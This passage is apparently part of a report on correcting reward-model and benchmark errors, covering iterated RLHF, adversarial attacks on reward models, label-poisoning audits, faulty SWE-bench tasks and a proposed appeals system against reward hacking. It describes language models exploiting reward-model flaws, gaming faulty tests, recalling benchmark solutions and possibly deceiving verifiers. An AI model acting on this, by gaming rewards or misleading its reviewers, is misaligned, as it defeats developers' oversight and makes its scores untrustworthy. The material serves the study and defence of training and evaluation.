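During training, verified scores are most useful for the kind of responses the model has started to produce. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that the reward model is less reliable for high-scoring responses because the original comparisons contain few of them. In iterated RLHF, people compare new responses from the current model, and the developer retrains the reward model on their choices before training the language model again. The survey calls this effective but expensive and slow.

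*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with the gold-and-proxy design. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled additional comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million.

In the first round, gold scores collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high KL divergence, as long as the language model restarted from its original weights each round. More data explains only part of this gain, because a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one. Pooling all the comparisons worked best. Over four rounds, pooling means processing 10,000 comparisons instead of 4,000 in each pass through the data, although people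 label 4,000 either way.

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. New errors kept appearing, and in every round the distributions of the two scores moved apart again at high KL divergence.

Correcting the reward model doesn't necessarily repair a language model that has already exploited it. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's model, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the model's weights with earlier ones helped on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable, but it discards what the language model learned in earlier rounds.

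These models are small, and human labellers may correct less than the gold model did, because more rounds of labels would not correct errors that the labellers share with the reward model.

### Searching for flaws before training finds them

A developer can also train an attacker to find the reward model's flaws, then add the attacker's outputs to the training data as examples of bad responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called Adv-RM. The attacker is a language model rewarded for responses that the target reward model scores above the average for ordinary responses but a second reward model scores very low. The researchers keep the responses on which the two reward models disagree most, pair each with an ordinary response and label the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and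 retrain the reward model from scratch.

The attack exposed a different flaw in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack's response was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs they checked.

With the retrained reward model, language models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary one. In a test with a gold model, the best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the decline came later. Two rounds of attack and retraining raised the total compute from 224 to 672 A100 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the extra compute costs about $900, less than a fifth of the price of 1,000 human comparisons at $5 each. Adding many more than 1,000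 adversarial pairs made the results worse, probably because the pairs were too similar.

After two rounds, the Adv-RM attack no longer worked. But it can find only flaws on which the two reward models disagree, so it misses responses that every reward model overrates, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues point out that it also searches only ordinary language. Their own gibberish attack has neither limit, so it may still work on a reward model that has passed the Adv-RM test.

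Developers can also use disagreement between reward models to choose which responses to verify, but only when the disagreement is unusually large. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 on the attack's responses but only −0.05 on ordinary ones, so having people check the ordinary responses with slightly more disagreement would be little better than choosing at random.

Fresh labels and adversarial retraining catch different errors. Fresh labels can correct an error that all the reward models share, as long as the human labellers don't share it too, but only after training has started to exploit it. Adversarial retraining can find an error earlier and without human labels, but only if another reward model scores the output differently. A developer with the resources for both should run the adversarial search first, then use human labels to correct the errors that training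 still exploits.

### How often to audit

Retraining corrects a scorer's errors, but a developer or voter who manipulates scores on purpose may also respond to the threat of an audit. With $V$, $C$ and $F$ again standing for the value of a false score, its cost and the penalty, let $s$ be the share of $V$ that the manipulator keeps even after the operator corrects the score. Manipulation then breaks even at a detection rate of

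$$p^* = \frac{V-C}{(1-s)V+F}.$$

If the operator audits a random share $a$ of entries and an audit catches manipulation with probability $q$, the detection rate is $aq$. The operator therefore has to audit at least $p^*/q$ of all entries.

In the earlier invented example, a false rank was worth $100,000, cost $20,000 to obtain and carried a penalty of $150,000. Suppose the $100,000 arrives evenly over 12 months and an audit catches 80% of manipulation.

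| Time until correction | Detection rate needed | Share of entries to audit | Share to audit without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 40% | 100% |
| 3 months | 36% | 44% | Impossible |
| 6 months | 40% | 50% | Impossible |
| 12 months | 53% | 67% | Impossible |

Without a penalty, even auditing every entry can't deter manipulation if correcting a score takes three months, because the manipulator keeps $25,000 when caught and all $100,000 otherwise. A penalty of $900,000 would lower the 40% in the first row to 10%.

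An operator can also make all scores expire sooner, whether or not anyone suspects manipulation. If scores expire after two months and developers have to take a new test, a false score is worth $16,700, less than the $20,000 it costs, so no audits are necessary. This works only if the manipulator has to pay again for each test, and it works less well when the gain comes early. If half of the $100,000 arrives on the day of the announcement, a false score is worth about $58,000 in its first two months, and the operator still needs a detection rate of 18%.

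Random audits are poor at detecting a small number of carefully chosen false labels. In the attack by Shi and colleagues, about 510 flips among 102,000 comparisons damaged a reward model's judgement of safety. Checking a random 1% of the labels would cost about $5,100 and include about five of the flips. If trusted judges disagree with a quarter of honest labels, the developer would expect about 255 disagreements without an attack and two or three more with one, a difference too small to notice when the count typically varies by 14 by chance. A better audit would check the 510 labels that most influence safety scores. It would cost half as much and could find many of the flips if the developer ranks labels much as the attacker did.

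### Checking labellers without trusted answers

Operators can check some labellers by comparing their answers. Plain agreement is a bad test, because labellers who copy from a language model agree with each other very well. To correct for this, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, have the operator also collect a language model's answers and compare labellers only within groups of questions to which the model gave the same answer. A labeller's score is how often they agree with a colleague on the same question, minus how often the two labellers' answers to different questions in the group match.

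For example, suppose careful labellers answer A to 70% of the questions that the language model answers with A. Two careful labellers might agree 80% of the time on the same question. On different questions they would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so their score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A labeller who copies the language model always answers A to these questions, which matches a careful labeller 70% of the time whether the questions are the same or different, so the copier's score is zero.

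The method works only if careful labellers' answers have more in common than copied answers do, after accounting for the language model's answer. This condition held on two datasets of subjective labels when the operator and the copiers used the same language model. The method is much less reliable against a labeller who works out the honest answer and then chooses when to misreport it. The researchers say catching such labellers may take a substantial number of trusted answers, so the method can't replace checks for targeted flips.

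### Faulty tasks and manipulated scores

A benchmark can need correction even if nobody has manipulated it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features that weren't in the description.

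Those faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model that doesn't cheat fails all of them, it can't score above about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The audit started from tasks that a model often failed, so it was good at finding tests that were too strict but could easily miss ones that were too lenient. Finding lenient tests requires checking successful runs as well.

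Faulty tasks can also reveal that a model has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled release notes that named a setting the tests required but the task description left out. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. But the solutions are in public software that AI developers commonly use as training data, so this doesn't prove that anyone meant to inflate a score.

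OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

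The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to the engineers, 66% of the tasks were sound, and another 9% mainly had tests that let incomplete solutions through. A model that passed all of these would score only 75%, so at least 5 points of the best score must come from tasks that the engineers considered unfair in some other way. A model could have passed those by guessing the unstated requirement or remembering the solution, or the engineers could have been too strict.

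Repairing a lenient test makes manipulation harder because incomplete solutions no longer pass. Repairing a strict test mainly makes the score fairer to models that solve the tasks legitimately, though it also removes an advantage for models that have seen the solution. An operator who removes tasks should rescore every model on those that remain. If 30% of the tasks are impossible and a model passes 56% of the full set, removing the impossible tasks raises its score to 80% even though the model hasn't changed.

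These corrections took the engineers at least 828 reviews of SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 of SWE-bench Pro. At an assumed $200 per review, those would cost about $166,000 and $286,000. SWE-bench Verified needed correction even though, before its release, three experts had checked each of the 1,699 problems from which OpenAI selected it.

### When manipulators adapt to corrections or corrupt them

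Each correction reveals part of what the operator checks. If the operator announces that it removed a model for copying public fixes, the next developer knows to hide the copying. This is a serious problem for a fixed list of checks but much less of one for random audits, because a developer who knows that the operator will audit 40% of entries still doesn't know how to avoid being audited. Audits also deter manipulation only if developers know they are frequent. The operator should therefore publish the audit rate and the penalty, but not which entries it will audit or the full list of checks. It should also test new entries for new exploits and every past one.

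Corrections affect a training process only through the scores it receives. Restarting the language model removes what it had learned about the previous reward model's flaws, which may be one reason restarting worked so well for Wolf and colleagues. Developers, however, remember what they learned from earlier corrections, and outsiders can share it.

A manipulator can also attack the correction. Adv-RM labels its pairs without asking people, so an attacker who corrupts the second reward model could make it reject some good kind of answer, and retraining would then teach the target to reject it too. Having people check a sample of the pairs would reduce this risk. Judge models aren't always an adequate substitute. For one of the three reward models, people confirmed 83% of the attack's successes, but one judge model confirmed 71% and another only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the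 attack may have worked on the judge models too.

Those who correct a benchmark may also have a stake in its scores. OpenAI competes on the coding benchmarks it audited, and removing tasks can change which company's model ranks first. The audit is easier to trust because OpenAI described its method and the disagreements between reviewers in detail, but a second audit by someone with no model on the leaderboard would be better evidence.

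A proposal from August 2026 treats reward hacking as a problem of institutional design and outlines something like a court system for AI training. A model that finds a task impossible can appeal, but it must attach evidence that is easy to check, such as proof that a file is missing. After each task, the model reports whether it cheated and earns a separate reward for an accurate report. A verifier with an archive of past exploits gives an independent verdict. A more expensive reviewer decides cases where the report and verdict conflict, and checks a random sample of those where they agree. People make the final decision in the hardest cases.

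The model also has to predict whether its appeal will succeed, and its penalty is the square of its prediction error. This penalty rewards honest predictions from a model, as it does from labellers.

Appeals would be especially useful for faulty tasks. When a test requires a function name that the description never mentions, an honest model can earn the reward only by luck, so training favours models that guess or cheat. With an appeal, the model has an alternative to guessing or cheating, and the operator learns which task to fix. However, the proposal has not been tested in experiments, and a model that deceives both the verifier and the reviewer would still get away with cheating.

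### Comparing the corrections

Because penalties don't deter a training process, the right correction depends partly on who or what is inflating the score.

| Correction | Cost to the defender | What it adds to the manipulator's cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified rewards | About 300 trusted scores per model to detect a 10-point difference, and 100 times as many for 1 point | Corrupting the ordinary scores achieves nothing, so the manipulator has to mislead the trusted judges | There are too many options to verify, or the judges are wrong |
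| Fresh labels and iterated retraining | About $5,000 per 1,000 comparisons, plus retraining | Training needs more optimisation to reach a harmful error | Labellers share the error, or the language model continues from weights that already exploit it |
| Adversarial retraining | About $900 in extra computing for a small reward model | The same search stops working after two rounds | All the reward models share the error, or the attacker searches a different kind of text |
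| Random audits | The price of an audit for 40% of entries in the example | An expected penalty, and the loss of the gain when caught | There is no penalty, or the gain arrives before the correction |
| Scores that expire | A new test for every model at each renewal | The manipulator has to pay again for each test | The same method works on the next test at no extra cost |
| Comparing labellers with one another | Several labels per question, plus a language model's answers | Copying earns nothing, so labellers have to do the work | Labellers misreport deliberately |
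| Benchmark revision | Roughly $170,000 to $290,000 in engineers' time | Incomplete solutions stop passing, if the revision fixes lenient tests | Reviewers examine only failed tasks, or the new answers become public |
| Appeals by the model | Time to review appeals, including false ones | Nothing directly, but honest models have less reason to cheat | The model can deceive the reviewer |
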